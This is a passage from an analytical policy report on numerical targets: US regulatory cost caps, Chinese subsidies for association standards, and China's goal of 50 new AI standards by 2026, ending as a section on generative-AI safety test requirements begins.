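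However, a cap depends on accurate cost estimates. The Department of Homeland Security claimed $47.7 billion in savings. The GW Regulatory Studies Center questions this figure because two of the department's actions ended security requirements for chemical plants that had already lapsed in July 2023, when Congress let the underlying law expire. It raises a similar objection to the Treasury's $128.6 billion, since most of the Treasury's entries concern obsolete tax documents. That objection seems weaker if nearly all of the savings came from the change to company ownership reports, which were a recent requirement. OIRA has not published its calculations for individual actions, so outsiders can't settle the matter. In a separate tally, *2025* (2026), the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, found net savings of $129.7 billion for the calendar year, mostly from two actions.

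There is better evidence that agencies issued fewer new rules. They issued 43 economically significant rules in Trump's first year back in office, compared with 70 in Biden's first year and 54 in Obama's. The American Action Forum credits the cap with largely holding down new costs. But there is no comparison group, as Scotland was in the studies of English hospitals, and a president who dislikes regulation would probably have issued fewer rules even without a target. Agencies issued only 23 such rules in Trump's first year under the milder two-for-one order, so it is hard to credit the tougher ratio with the low figure in 2025.

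Neither the ratio nor the cap measures what regulations achieve. A safety rule that costs firms $200 million a year and prevents $500 million in injuries uses up as much of an agency's allowance as a useless rule with the same cost. An earlier order still requires agencies to weigh benefits against costs, as Clark's guidance reminds them, but the published totals leave out benefits. Coglianese and colleagues found no sign that first-term deregulation had boosted the economy, since growth before the pandemic largely continued earlier trends. The evidence for these targets is therefore mostly about agencies' output, with some estimates of lower compliance costs and very little on whether people were better off.

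The announced ratios were misleading, even though the American agencies had no Soviet-style production plan and their critics could read the lists and publish a recount. Nobody had to invent a repeal to produce these ratios, because OIRA's public definitions made a ratio well above ten to one likely before agencies had reported any actions.

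## Subsidies and the growth of association standards in China

While President Trump's orders pushed American agencies to remove rules, many local governments in China pay organisations a fixed sum for each new standard they write. These subsidies cover standards on every subject, and AI is a small part of them. Over the past decade, the number of *association standards*, one kind of Chinese standard, has grown from almost none to more than 100,000. This is a closer precedent for an AI standards target than patents or hospital waits, because it also involves counting standards.

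### Who writes Chinese standards, and who has to follow them

Beijing's local rules, in Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市标准化办法* (2022), list national, sector, local, association and enterprise standards. National standards are either mandatory or recommended.

| Kind of standard | Who issues it | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national | Central government | Everyone it covers |
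| Recommended national | Central government | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Sector | A ministry or similar body, for its own industry | Usually nobody |
| Local | A provincial or city government | Usually nobody |
| Association | An industry or professional association | Members, if they have agreed to |
| Enterprise | A single firm | The firm itself, once it has declared the standard publicly |

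Under the national rules in State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the government is supposed to issue a mandatory national standard for any technical requirement that protects people's health, lives or property, national security or the environment. Association standards, by contrast, are voluntary. Xiamen Administration for Market Regulation's *关于进一步做好团体标准企业标准有关工作的意见* (2022), a city's guidance on association and enterprise standards, explains that members adopt them by agreement and that outsiders may use them if they wish. The association is responsible for the content and the consequences.

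Associations of information technology firms began writing their own standards around 2000, according to *Research on Competition Strategy of Enterprises Considering Association Standards* (Niu and Ma, 2026). But the state gave these standards no official place until March 2015, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to reform standardisation. The plan aimed to let the market supply some of the standards that government bodies had previously written. A revised standardisation law gave association standards legal status in 2018.

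Ministries then promoted association standards widely. In *The Evolution and Thematic Analysis of China's Association Standard Policies*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that 21 of the 26 ministries and commissions issued 498 national and sector policies mentioning these standards from 2015 to 2024. Only 15 of the policies were mainly about association standards, and more than four-fifths mentioned them fewer than five times.

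### The price of a standard

Local governments added money. SESEC's *Translation of the National and Association Standard Subsidies for Various Provinces* (2025) gathers subsidy rules from 21 provinces and cities. SESEC is a project that European institutions fund to follow Chinese standards policy, and its text is an unofficial translation of an article on the Chinese platform WeChat. These are some of the rates:

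| Place | For leading a national standard (yuan) | For an association standard (yuan) | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A development zone in Shanxi | 1,000,000 | None listed | None listed |
| Sichuan | 300,000 | None listed | 800,000 a year per organisation for national and sector standards |
| Ningxia | 300,000 | 80,000 | Association standards need broad coverage and effective application |
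| Hubei | 200,000 | 50,000 | At most 10 national and 5 association standards |
| Dalian | 200,000 | 50,000 | None listed |
| Beijing | None listed | 100,000 to 200,000 | 1 million a year per organisation |
| Shenzhen | None listed | Up to 100,000 | Five-year scheme from October 2019 |
| Dongguan | None listed | Up to 30,000 | 5 a year per association; scheme ended in December 2024 |

Subsidies for international standards are higher, up to 10 million yuan in the Shanxi zone. Sichuan has raised its payment for leading a national standard from 40,000 to 300,000 yuan.

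Caps restrict how much some schemes pay. In Sichuan, an organisation that leads three national standards in a year reaches the cap with the third, for which it receives only 200,000 yuan, and would receive nothing for a fourth. Hubei would spend no more than 250,000 yuan on association standards across the province, less than Sichuan's subsidy for a single national standard. Some of the listed schemes, including Shenzhen's, Dongguan's and a five-year scheme in Qingdao that began in 2017, had expired by the time SESEC published its translation, but SESEC kept them as a guide to what might replace them. The compilation therefore gives a fair idea of the rates that governments have offered, but not of how much they paid in 2025.

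Most of the schemes pay for output, whether or not anyone uses it. Ningxia's scheme is an exception because it asks for effective application, and a small calculation with invented costs shows why that could matter. Suppose a thin standard costs an association 15,000 yuan to write and a thorough one costs 60,000. At Dongguan's flat rate of 30,000 yuan, the thin one makes a profit of 15,000 and the thorough one a loss of 30,000. Now suppose that the thin standard has a 10% chance of passing Ningxia's test and the thorough one has an 80% chance. The expected payments are

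0.1 × 80,000 = 8,000 yuan and 0.8 × 80,000 = 64,000 yuan.

The association now loses an average of 7,000 yuan on the thin standard and gains 4,000 on the thorough one. This holds only if officials in Ningxia find out whether anyone applies the standard. If they rely on the association's own claim, both standards pass and the thin one is again more profitable.

Association standards also earn a firm extra points when it applies to the industry ministry for recognition as a specialised and innovative company, according to Cheng and colleagues. Official guidance from 2022, translated in full in SESEC's *Opinions on Promoting the High-quality Development of Association Standards* (2022), encourages companies and universities to give association standards more weight when they award professional titles. An engineer may therefore want to help write a standard even in a city that offers no subsidy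 for it.

### How fast the number grew

*Study on the Interactive Evolution Mechanism between Standards, Public Concern, and Policy* (Zou, Zhou and Xu, 2026) reports that 8,309 associations had published 105,051 standards on the national platform by May 2025. Niu and Ma count 113,099 by 15 September, an increase of about 8,000 in roughly four months.

*A Study on the Development Characteristics and Trends of Chinese Association Standards* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest analysis of these documents, covering more than 100,000 standards published on the platform from 2015 to 2024. It reports average growth of 87% a year, enough to double the total about every 13 months. It also divides the standards into two groups, with compound growth rates of 67% for associations registered with the national civil affairs ministry and 81% for those registered with local authorities. A total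 can't have a higher compound growth rate than both of its parts over the same period, so the 87% must come from a different method or period.

One possible explanation is that the figure is a simple average of yearly growth rates, which early jumps can inflate. If output goes from 100 to 300 and then stays at 300, the average of the two yearly rates is 100%, but the compound rate is only 73%. Either way, fast growth is less remarkable because association standards had no official standing before 2015. Some of the growth may also come from documents that ministries or local governments would have issued themselves under the old system.

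Judging by the keywords in association standards, AI is a growing but still very small subject. "Artificial intelligence" appears 137 times in standards from nationally registered associations since 2022, up from 23 times between 2018 and 2021, and 97 times in those from locally registered associations since 2022. The most common keyword in standards from local associations is "services", with 3,325 occurrences, while "cultivation" of crops has 1,110, "cooking" 925 and "concrete" 580.

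"Safety" is much more common, appearing 1,160 times in national associations' standards and 1,390 times in local associations' standards. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that some of these standards should not be association standards, because minimum safety requirements generally belong in national standards, often mandatory ones. An association can add a stricter requirement or cover a new product that government standards do not yet cover. But if a basic protection exists only as an association standard, a firm can ignore it.

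### Splitting and the December peak

Wang and colleagues looked for splitting among the ten associations that had published the most standards on services. These associations had published 763 standards, 21 of which they had issued as 118 separate parts, an average of between five and six parts each. The paper gives a "fragmentation rate" of 13.7% without showing the calculation. The rate fits if the 763 counts each split standard once. The associations would then have issued 742 whole standards and 118 parts, or 860 documents, and

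118 / 860 = 13.7%.

If the 763 already includes the parts, the associations wrote only 666 different standards, and splitting raised their count by about 15%. If it doesn't, splitting raised the count by about 13%. Either increase is enough to matter when associations compete with each other, but far too small to explain the growth from almost nothing to 100,000, even if splitting was equally common elsewhere.

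Splitting a standard isn't necessarily gaming. A standard for elderly care might reasonably have one part on meals and another on staff training, so that a catering firm needs to read only the first. Wang and colleagues accept that splitting can make standards easier to apply. They object only to excessive splitting, which adds costs and makes the parts less consistent. Their count doesn't show which of the 21 were split for good reasons. To find out, someone would have to read the 118 parts and check whether different people use them. Flat subsidies do give associations a motive to split standards. An association in Dongguan could have received five times as much for a standard in five parts, if the city paid for each part separately.

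The number of new association standards also usually peaks in December. Wang and colleagues suggest that some associations may hurry to publish because they have to complete performance reviews and self-assessments before the end of the year. The peak resembles the year-end rush in patent applications, but the evidence is weaker because Wang and colleagues chart only monthly totals, with no comparison group or measure of quality.

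A December peak could still do harm, whatever its cause. If many committees in one field finish at the same time, they probably also need reviewers at the same time, and Wang and colleagues warn that a shortage of experts may lower quality.

### A hundred standards for ready meals

Associations can be both quick and wasteful in setting standards, as they were for prepared dishes, which factories cook or partly cook for people to heat at home. Sales grew rapidly during the pandemic, and in February 2022 the newspaper *Legal Daily* and other media reported doubts about the safety of the ingredients. Associations and local governments responded within months. Zou and colleagues count 19 local standards and 25 association standards from 2022 and 2023, and another 15 local and 76 association standards from 2024 onwards. By 15 April 2025 there were 39 local and 105 association standards in 19 provinces.

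One of these standards covers Yellow River carp, another covers fermented mandarin fish from Huizhou, and a third covers how to heat sweet and sour pork. Associations wrote dozens of standards for prepared dishes while the boundaries of the category were still unsettled. China had no official definition of a prepared dish until March 2024, when six central government departments issued one. Work on a national standard for terms and classification began the same year.

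Zou and colleagues conclude that standards bodies compete to be first when a subject attracts attention, and that this leads to repeated and poor-quality standards. The evidence for repetition is fairly good, because the counts and titles show several bodies writing standards on similar subjects. The evidence for poor quality is weaker, because they did not test the content of the standards. Two standards may well need different storage temperatures if they cover different fish.

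The same speed can be valuable. In January 2016 an association of textile traders published China's first standard for masks that protect the general public against fine-particle smog. In 2020 a food trade association issued the first one for children's snacks, with requirements for ingredients, additives and nutrition. Zou and colleagues find that associations often respond to public concern faster than the bodies that write national standards, and sometimes before the government has a policy. A target for the number of standards would lose this advantage if it discouraged associations from starting early, as would a rule that made them wait for a national definition.

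The public is unlikely to notice most bad standards. Hardly anyone outside the building industry, for example, knows whether a standard for concrete is any good. Zou and colleagues found 3,816 relevant posts about association standards on Weibo, a large Chinese social network, posted between 2015 and 2024. That is about one post for every 27 standards, and the posts cluster around food, masks and refunds for children's online games.

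### What is known about use

Firms do use some association standards. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of listed manufacturers in Zhejiang province that matched firms certified to association standards with similar uncertified firms and found that certification improved business performance. This is encouraging, but better-run firms may be more likely to seek certification, and matching can only adjust for differences that researchers can measure. Better business performance also doesn't show that the standards reduce accidents.

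In December 2025 Shanghai's market regulator published 18 cases of standards that had achieved notable results in use. They include a local standard for driverless container lorries in ports and a national one for establishing whether two people are full siblings. Organisations nominated their own cases and officials chose among them, so the list shows that standards can be useful but not how many are.

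There is no comparable figure for the uptake of association standards as a whole. The Standardization Administration of China's *团体标准组织综合绩效评价指标体系* (2024), an index used to appraise associations, comes closest to setting an official expectation. An association receives full marks for pilot projects if it has tried out more than 20% of the standards it published in the past three years. This suggests that officials would regard trials of one standard in five as a good result, although firms may use many standards without a formal trial.

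Association standards also have basic drafting problems. *Brief Analysis of Problems in China's Publication of Association Standards and Recommendations* (Li, 2026) found shortcomings in their cover pages, prefaces, statements of scope and main texts. An unclear scope matters more than a bad cover page because it leaves a firm unsure whether the standard applies to its product.

### Selling places on the drafting list

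The preface of a Chinese standard lists the organisations that drafted it, and the subsidy an organisation receives can depend on its place in the list. In Yunnan, the organisation that leads a new national standard can receive up to 300,000 yuan, the second up to 200,000, and those listed third or lower up to 150,000. A company might therefore gain from being listed on a standard to which it contributed nothing. It could also use the listing to impress customers or earn points towards official recognition.

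In April 2024 the State Administration for Market Regulation published draft guidance on supervising standards, *关于加强标准制定与实施监督工作的指导意见（征求意见稿）* (2024), which would have officials investigate associations that charge improper fees for being named as an author of a standard. The regulator planned to publish the offenders and the outcome of each case on the national platform. In the same draft, it called for action on outdated and overlapping standards and criticised pilot projects whose organisers care more about applying for pilot status than about doing the work.

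The 2024 index says more explicitly that an association may not charge for joining the drafting group, for being named, or for a higher place in the list. An association may collect money for writing a standard, but no more than the work costs, and it must disclose its fees. An association penalized for improper charges within the past three years fails one of the appraisal's basic conditions.

A ban is good evidence that a practice exists, because officials seldom prohibit something that nobody does, but it doesn't show how common the practice is. Neither the draft nor the index gives the number of associations that have sold places on drafting lists or the usual price. Selling a place doesn't necessarily make a standard worse if competent experts wrote it and the buyer only added a name. The practice is more likely to inflate the number of standards, because an association that earns fees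 from each list of drafters profits from every additional standard, whether or not anyone needs it.

### The turn from quantity to quality

China's leaders have acknowledged for some years that the number of standards is a poor goal. In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a national standardisation outline (Xinhua, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家标准化发展纲要》*) that aimed to shift standardisation by 2025 from growth in quantity and scale to quality and results. The market regulator's draft repeated this aim in 2024.

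The outline sets no target for the total number of standards. Its numerical goals include writing a national standard in less than 18 months on average and adopting at least 85% of international standards. However, another goal is for more than half of certain publicly supported research projects to produce results that can contribute to standards. This is still an output target, and researchers with nothing worth standardising may feel obliged to propose something.

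Other parts of the outline increase the pressure to produce more standards. It calls for the market to supply a much larger share of standards and for important technical standards to be rewarded. It also tells provinces to include standardisation when they appraise governments and officials, but doesn't specify whether to measure the number of standards, their quality or their use. *China National Standardization Development*, a summary by the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, notes both the emphasis on quality and the call for government subsidies.

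The 2022 guidance followed the same pattern. It acknowledged that many association standards were poorly targeted or performed badly, and it forbade associations to profit from standards work. It also encouraged ministries and local governments to reward standards with remarkable results. Limiting rewards to such standards is sensible, but it leaves each local government to decide what counts as remarkable.

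The appraisal of associations has shifted further than subsidies have from rewarding output to rewarding use. In the 2024 index, 30 of the 100 points depend directly on the use of an association's standards. These include up to 8 for standards that testing and certification bodies rely on, up to 6 for use in contracts, tenders and firms' own public declarations, and up to 5 for adoption by government. Firms' declarations are a useful measure because, under the regulator's draft, a firm that publicly declares a standard has to meet its requirements, and officials can act if it doesn't. The index therefore comes close to measuring compliance as well as use.

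The index still partly rewards quantity. An association receives half a point for each standard based on a new product, technology or service, up to 5 points, so standards beyond the tenth don't raise its score. This cap gives large associations little reason to keep adding such standards, but a small association with six still has a reason to add four more.

Some of the checks are also easy to satisfy. To prevent duplication, the technical requirements in a new standard may not overlap by more than 30% with those in existing ones. The association can prove this with either a similarity report or its own declaration. Even if done honestly, a similarity check might miss two standards that regulate the same dish in different words. An association can also earn the full 4 points for sales by selling more than 1,000 copies of a standard, and its own members might buy them.

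Shanghai's regulator stated the change most clearly in a December 2025 notice, when it asked organisations to shift their focus from writing standards to applying them. Two months earlier, in a notice with two partner bodies, the city's market regulator had named ten model association standards, chosen partly for their results in use. Both notices offer publicity, which may be a stronger incentive for an association seeking members than for a company that already has customers.

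The subsidy rules have changed less. Ningxia pays for association standards that people apply, Guangxi for those it has selected as important, and Jiangsu for pilot projects that put them into practice. But Dalian introduced its flat payments in 2024, three years after the national outline, and they run for five years. Sichuan's and Shanxi's rates, as SESEC lists them, don't depend on whether anyone uses the standard. The central government encouraged rewards for standards in the same year it decided to end patent subsidies.

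It is not known how much of the growth the subsidies caused. The caps suggest that they paid for only a fraction of it in places such as Hubei, and the new law, the points for official recognition and real demand from industry also encouraged growth. Cheng and colleagues conclude that association standards still depend on government support and have not become fully market-driven, but they base this on reading policies and do not estimate what would have happened without that support. Researchers could use the expired schemes to estimate how many standards the subsidies added, for example by comparing Dongguan, where payments stopped at the end of 2024, with similar cities that kept their subsidies. They could then check whether firms had been using the kinds of standard that associations stopped writing.

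## China's target of 50 new AI standards by 2026

In 2024 China's central government called for more than 50 new AI standards by 2026, although it has no national target for the number of standards overall. Only national and sector standards count towards the AI target, so it excludes the association standards that local governments subsidise.

### Three numbers

The target comes from the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released in July 2024 together with the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). The guidelines set three goals for 2026: more than 50 new national and sector standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards.

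The goal of 50 standards measures output. The goal for companies comes closer to measuring uptake, but the Chinese term covers publicising a standard as well as putting it into practice. A firm that redesigned its product would count, but a firm that sent two engineers to a training day might count too. Participation in an international standard can likewise mean anything from leading the work to sending a few comments.

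The guidelines attach no reward or penalty to any of these numbers. They encourage employers to include standards experts in their schemes for professional assessment and incentives, which rewards standards work in general rather than meeting the targets. Officials who miss the target may be embarrassed, but the guidelines contain nothing like the bonuses Soviet managers lost for missing targets or the star ratings of English hospitals.

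China had set a smaller target in 2020, when SAC's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* called for preparatory research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, on subjects that included ethics. The 2024 target is for finished standards, and its main purpose is industrial. The 2024 guidelines give the goal as "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry" and mention safety alongside growth.

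### Safety is one area of seven

The guidelines divide AI standards into seven areas, and a diagram lists the topics in each.

| Area | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general | 5 | Terminology, testing, management |
| Basic support | 8 | Data, chips, computing centres |
| Key technologies | 12 | Large models, AI agents, computer vision |
| Products and services | 5 | Robots, vehicles, digital humans |
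| Manufacturing | 8 | Design, production, marketing |
| Industry applications | 10 | Finance, healthcare, education |
| Safety and governance | 2 | Safety and security; governance |

The diagram happens to have 50 topics, and two of them, or 4%, are safety and governance. This share somewhat understates their importance because both topics are broad. Safety ranges from training data and algorithms to labels on AI-generated content, and governance includes robustness, fairness and ethical review. A standard for vehicles or medical AI could also contain safety requirements. On the other hand, the Chinese word for safety also means security, so a standard that protects a server from hackers also falls under the safety topic.

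The guidelines set no minimum for any area, so 51 standards for chips and none for safety would meet the target.

The draft that MIIT opened for comment in January 2024 had the same three numbers, but it also required at least 60% of the plans and projects behind the standards to concern general key technologies or the development of applications. If committees had written exactly 50 standards, that would have left at most 20 for everything else, probably including terminology, hardware and safety.

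Targets for the number of standards and for the share of a favoured type work better together than either does alone. With only a share target, a committee with 15 favoured standards out of 50 could raise its share from 30% to 60% without writing any new ones, by dropping 25 of the others. Also requiring a total of 50 would prevent this. If the total were the only target, committees could meet it by writing whichever standards were easiest.

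The 60% rule would probably have limited the number of safety standards. Dropping it removed that limit but didn't set a minimum. The final guidelines don't explain the change. They add manufacturing as a separate area, so MIIT was evidently still interested in applications.

### Who writes the standards

Three committees do much of the standards work. The newest, MIIT/TC1, prepares sector standards for the ministry. When it met on 31 December 2025, it was about a year old and, according to SESEC, had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups. MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, told the meeting that standards work should be "fast, superior, and strong".

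China's AI standards subcommittee, SAC/SC42, writes mainly national standards and is the counterpart of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs its secretariat. The subcommittee has 27 working groups, 12 of them formed in 2024, and 602 member companies, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). The 2024 guidelines are its main guiding document, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

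The third committee, TC260, writes national standards for cybersecurity and has published more than 400. In March 2026 it announced a working group for AI safety, as Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reports. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group. Its 89 members include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and Siemens, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026).

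At its first meeting, the group discussed two planned mandatory standards. One is for AI services that imitate people, which members worried about because of over-reliance and the protection of children. The other would require AI agents to have safeguards such as human intervention in high-risk operations and an emergency shutdown. Some participants thought it was too early for binding rules because the technology is immature and nobody has clearly defined an agent.

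Companies would have to follow these two standards, unlike most of the documents in the count. But the group's leaders expect the first to be approved in April 2027, several months after the target's deadline. Because the target is a count, it gives more credit to a voluntary glossary finished in December than to a careful mandatory standard finished in April.

### Overlap and possible rivalry

The committees' subjects overlap. MIIT/TC1 has a benchmark for embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other physical bodies), and SAC/SC42 is preparing its own evaluation system for it. SAC/SC42 has also written a series on how AI agents identify and communicate with one another, while TC260 is working on how agents handle data. Those two committees also both deal with the risks of generative AI. This overlap doesn't prove duplication, because standards for connecting agents and for securing them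 may be equally necessary.

The evidence of rivalry is weaker and comes mostly from SESEC's interpretation. SESEC sees potential for competition between MIIT/TC1 and SAC/SC42. In its *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), SESEC interprets a set of drafts on AI hardware partly as an attempt at "early positioning ahead of other" committees. Experts in SAC/SC42 also wanted to publish a standard on generative AI risks before ISO and IEC finished theirs, so there is some pressure to be first, though in that case the competitors were international.

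The committees also show signs of cooperation. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) explains that MIIT administers the parent committee of SAC/SC42, so the ministry has a role in both of the supposed rivals. A national group coordinates who is responsible for which standard, and SAC/SC42 drew on TC260's safety framework for its own risk management standard. If the committees do compete on the number of standards, Chen and colleagues' patent research suggests that they might rush even after the national target has been met.

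### Five totals that measure different things

Chinese officials and committees have published several totals since the target began. Most of them are far above 50.

| Date | Reported by | Total | Kinds | Stage | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | SAC/SC42 | 136 | 83 national, 53 sector | Published | Not stated |
| December 2025 | SAC/SC42 | 344 | 136 national, 208 sector | Planned, including those already published | Not stated |
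| December 2025 | MIIT/TC1 | 88 | Not stated, probably sector | Past working-group review | Probably the committee's founding about a year earlier |
| June 2026 | SAC | More than 40 | National | Published | January 2025 |
| August 2026 | MIIT | Nearly 200 | Not stated | "Developed" | Not stated |

At a press conference on 26 August, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT, spoke of nearly 200 "key standards" for AI. That is almost four times China's target of 50, but the two figures may not be comparable. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) says in English that China had "formulated" the standards. The Chinese verb in 新华网's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026) means to research and develop, so the total could include finished drafts that no one has published. It could also include standards from before 2024. 孙 and 杨 (2026), in *工信部：我国已经有近200项人工智能关键标准成功研制*, present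 the figure as an achievement in governance, but neither they nor Xinhua provide a list showing how many of the standards concern safety.

MIIT/TC1's figure of 88 more clearly refers to standards at an early stage. The committee also reported 52 standards awaiting ministry approval, 22 awaiting final approval and 18 under research. It was therefore working on 180 standards if these are four separate groups, or 106 if the 88 include both groups awaiting approval. The committee described none of them as published.

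The two SAC/SC42 totals are hard to reconcile. For July 2025, one SESEC report gives 53 published sector standards and the other gives 197 that the committee had "identified". The later report then shows national standards rising from 83 to 136 in six months. That increase of 53 equals the number of sector standards published by July. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have added the sector standards to the national total by mistake.

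### How many are new and published?

The most useful figure for judging the target comes from SAC, which reported on 26 June 2026 that China had developed and published more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025, according to 钛媒体's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*. The figure has a clear start date and covers only published national standards, but it leaves out sector standards and anything published in the second half of 2024, both of which the target allows.

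In September the market regulator announced another 47 national standards on AI, voice interaction, smart services and similar subjects. If SAC had at least 41 by June, ten more would have taken it past 50. China has therefore almost certainly met the target. It would have missed only if fewer than ten of the 47 were about AI and the ministries had also issued hardly any sector standards in over two years.

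The number of AI standards depends partly on how they are classified. In an August announcement, the regulator listed a new vocabulary for AI medical devices under "high technology" but a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems under "everyday life". The driving standard is meant to reduce deaths and injuries from system failures and misjudgements. Counting only the standards listed under "high technology" would include the vocabulary but omit the driving standard.

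The count also depends on how committees divide their documents. In June 2026 officials launched a series on connecting AI agents, which 央视新闻's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026) reports as seven national standards. This suggests that officials count each part separately. The seven are guidance documents (GB/Z) rather than recommended national standards (GB/T), and the guidelines don't specify whether guidance documents count towards the 50.

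SESEC's reports name 27 published national documents from SAC/SC42 with standard numbers from 2025 or 2026. Nine are parts of a series that grades the intelligence of devices, seven are parts of the agent series, three cover large models, and two cover the scheduling of computing devices. Counting each series as one standard reduces the total from 27 to 10. Splitting standards into parts therefore nearly triples the count, a much larger effect than among the service associations that Wang and colleagues studied. But SESEC probably paid most attention to the large series, so the ratio for all new AI standards may well be lower.

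Some of this splitting is reasonable, because a company that makes smart glasses can ignore the parts on televisions and car cockpits. Even so, one decision about format can account for nine of the 50 standards.

### How many are about safety?

Of the 27 documents, only GB/T 46347-2025 is plainly about safety. It concerns how well organisations manage AI risks. Several others touch on the subject. The working group for trustworthy AI wrote a standard on evaluating deep learning algorithms, and CESI describes the large-model series as a way to check safety as well as performance. The agent series includes identity checks, which could help trace an agent that does damage.

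The list leaves out TC260, which writes many of the safety standards, including GB/T 45654-2025 with its numerical test requirements for generative AI. The true share of safety standards is therefore higher than one in 27, though nobody has published a breakdown. When SAC announced its 40-odd standards, it cited server performance, large models and the grading of devices as examples, and presented the standards mainly as ways to cut development costs and help the industry grow.

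The international goal shows the same difference in scope. On 24 November 2026 the market regulator announced that China was leading work on 78 international AI standards, according to 王 (2026), in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*. That is almost four times the target, which required only participation. But by the end of 2025, experts from SAC/SC42 had led six published international standards, two of them from before 2024, and were leading five more. Much of the difference probably comes from which standards officials count. Of the 78, 49 are for particular industries. In *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, 付 (2026) lists smart cities, logistics and water management among the examples. The other 29 are more general, and their subjects include safety and trustworthiness.

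No comparable figure exists for the 1,000-company goal, the only one of the three that concerns use in China. SAC/SC42 and MIIT/TC1 together have about 1,400 members, but membership is a poor substitute because some organisations presumably belong to both, and members help write standards but don't necessarily apply them.

### Following two standards through the four steps

SAC published GB/T 46347-2025, the standard on risk management, on 5 October 2025. The standard scores an organisation on six abilities, from planning and communication to monitoring and review, and places it on a scale from "initial" to "optimization". It covers risks such as biased data, algorithmic discrimination, invasion of privacy and misuse of deepfakes.

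CESI has announced pilot assessments of companies in software, internet services, finance and defence, which is some evidence of uptake, but SESEC does not report the number of participants or the results. SESEC expects state-affiliated and large private companies to start asking their partners for such assessments, which would give firms a strong reason to take part.

Compliance is harder to define for a standard of this kind. A company with almost no risk management can take the assessment, score at the lowest level and still count as a user. The number of companies that moved up a level would therefore be more informative than the number assessed. Even a higher score would indicate only that a company's procedures had improved, and there is no evidence yet on whether such improvements reduce biased decisions or deepfakes.

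At the end of 2025, MIIT/TC1 said that its benchmark for embodied AI, a sector standard on performance, would soon be published. By then, a research institute had already used it for a first round of tests, with nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot, and six companies had completed the evaluation. A count of published standards would have left out the benchmark, although it had more documented users than the published standard on risk management.

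Complying with a benchmark means little more than running the test as described. The benchmark could lead to better robots or help buyers tell good robots from bad ones, but nobody has yet measured either effect. A performance score can't establish that a robot is safer, though one that performs well in nine scenarios might be.

### Did the target change what committees wrote?

There is no direct evidence that the target changed what SAC/SC42 wrote. SESEC writes that the target guides the committee's work, which shows that the committee takes it into account, but not that the committee wrote standards it would not otherwise have written or chose easier subjects. No study compares AI with a similar field that had no target.

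Some of the work was under way before July 2024. The project number of GB/T 46347-2025 begins with 2023, apparently the year the project started. By July 2025, SAC/SC42's working group for chips had published four national standards with 2025 numbers, all with nearly the same titles as association standards from 2021 to 2023. The group seems to have turned existing documents into national standards. This can be useful because a national standard has more authority, but it gives companies less new information than the same number of newly written standards would.

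Any effect of the target is more likely to show in the guidance documents. The agent series has project numbers beginning with 2025 and was published by June 2026. In July 2025, SAC/SC42 and other committees planned to finish three guidance documents on AI models for industry within nine months, while the national goal for ordinary standards is an average of less than 18 months. A committee short of its quota would therefore have good reason to prefer guidance documents. Seven of the ten drafts on chips and computing that working groups reviewed in April 2026 were guidance documents.

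SESEC also attributes the use of guidance documents to AI hardware changing too fast for a formal standard. It sees them as prototypes that committees can test and later convert into national standards, perhaps even mandatory ones. A wish to meet the target would lead to the same documents, so the choice of format can't show which motive mattered more. If guidance documents had become just as common for an equally immature technology with no count target, the target would be an unlikely cause. Later counts could also include the same text twice, once as guidance and again as a standard after conversion.

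The reviews suggest that committees don't approve drafts automatically and that the number of standards isn't all that matters. One of the ten drafts, on programming different kinds of chips in a uniform way, received overwhelmingly negative feedback because many major chip makers could not meet its requirements. In July 2025, participants had asked for changes to the names, definitions and structure of the drafts on industrial models. It is unclear, though, whether the committees rewrote the chip draft, dropped it or left it largely unchanged.

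### A low target

The target required about 20 standards a year between July 2024 and the end of 2026. MIIT/TC1 alone took 88 drafts through group review in roughly its first year. The target seems to have been too low to put much pressure on anyone, like the invented committee's quota of 3. If so, the most useful parts of the guidelines are the seven areas, which four government bodies agreed on, and the instruction to set up and improve technical committees. MIIT/TC1 was set up within months, although it is not known whether the guidelines were the reason.

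The main argument that the target rewards volume is that officials announce totals, such as 200 standards or 78, and seldom mention how many companies use them. Xie's call for speed and the long series of guidance documents also fit this reading. But the same officials would probably announce large totals without a target, and the guidelines offered no reward for exceeding 50. The modest reading fits the evidence better, so the target deserves little credit for the standards that now exist.

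A new target could be more demanding. If MIIT bases it on the "nearly 200" figure, as Soviet planners based quotas on past output, committees will have to match a total that may include drafts, old standards and separate parts of the same series. They could do this most easily by continuing to count such items.

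## Numerical test requirements for generative AI in China

The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets safety requirements for chatbots and other services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Unlike the target of 50, its numerical requirements cover how many questions a developer should put to a model before release and what share of the answers must be acceptable. More than a thousand services have gone through the official procedure that this standard and its predecessor support.

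### From a technical document to a national standard

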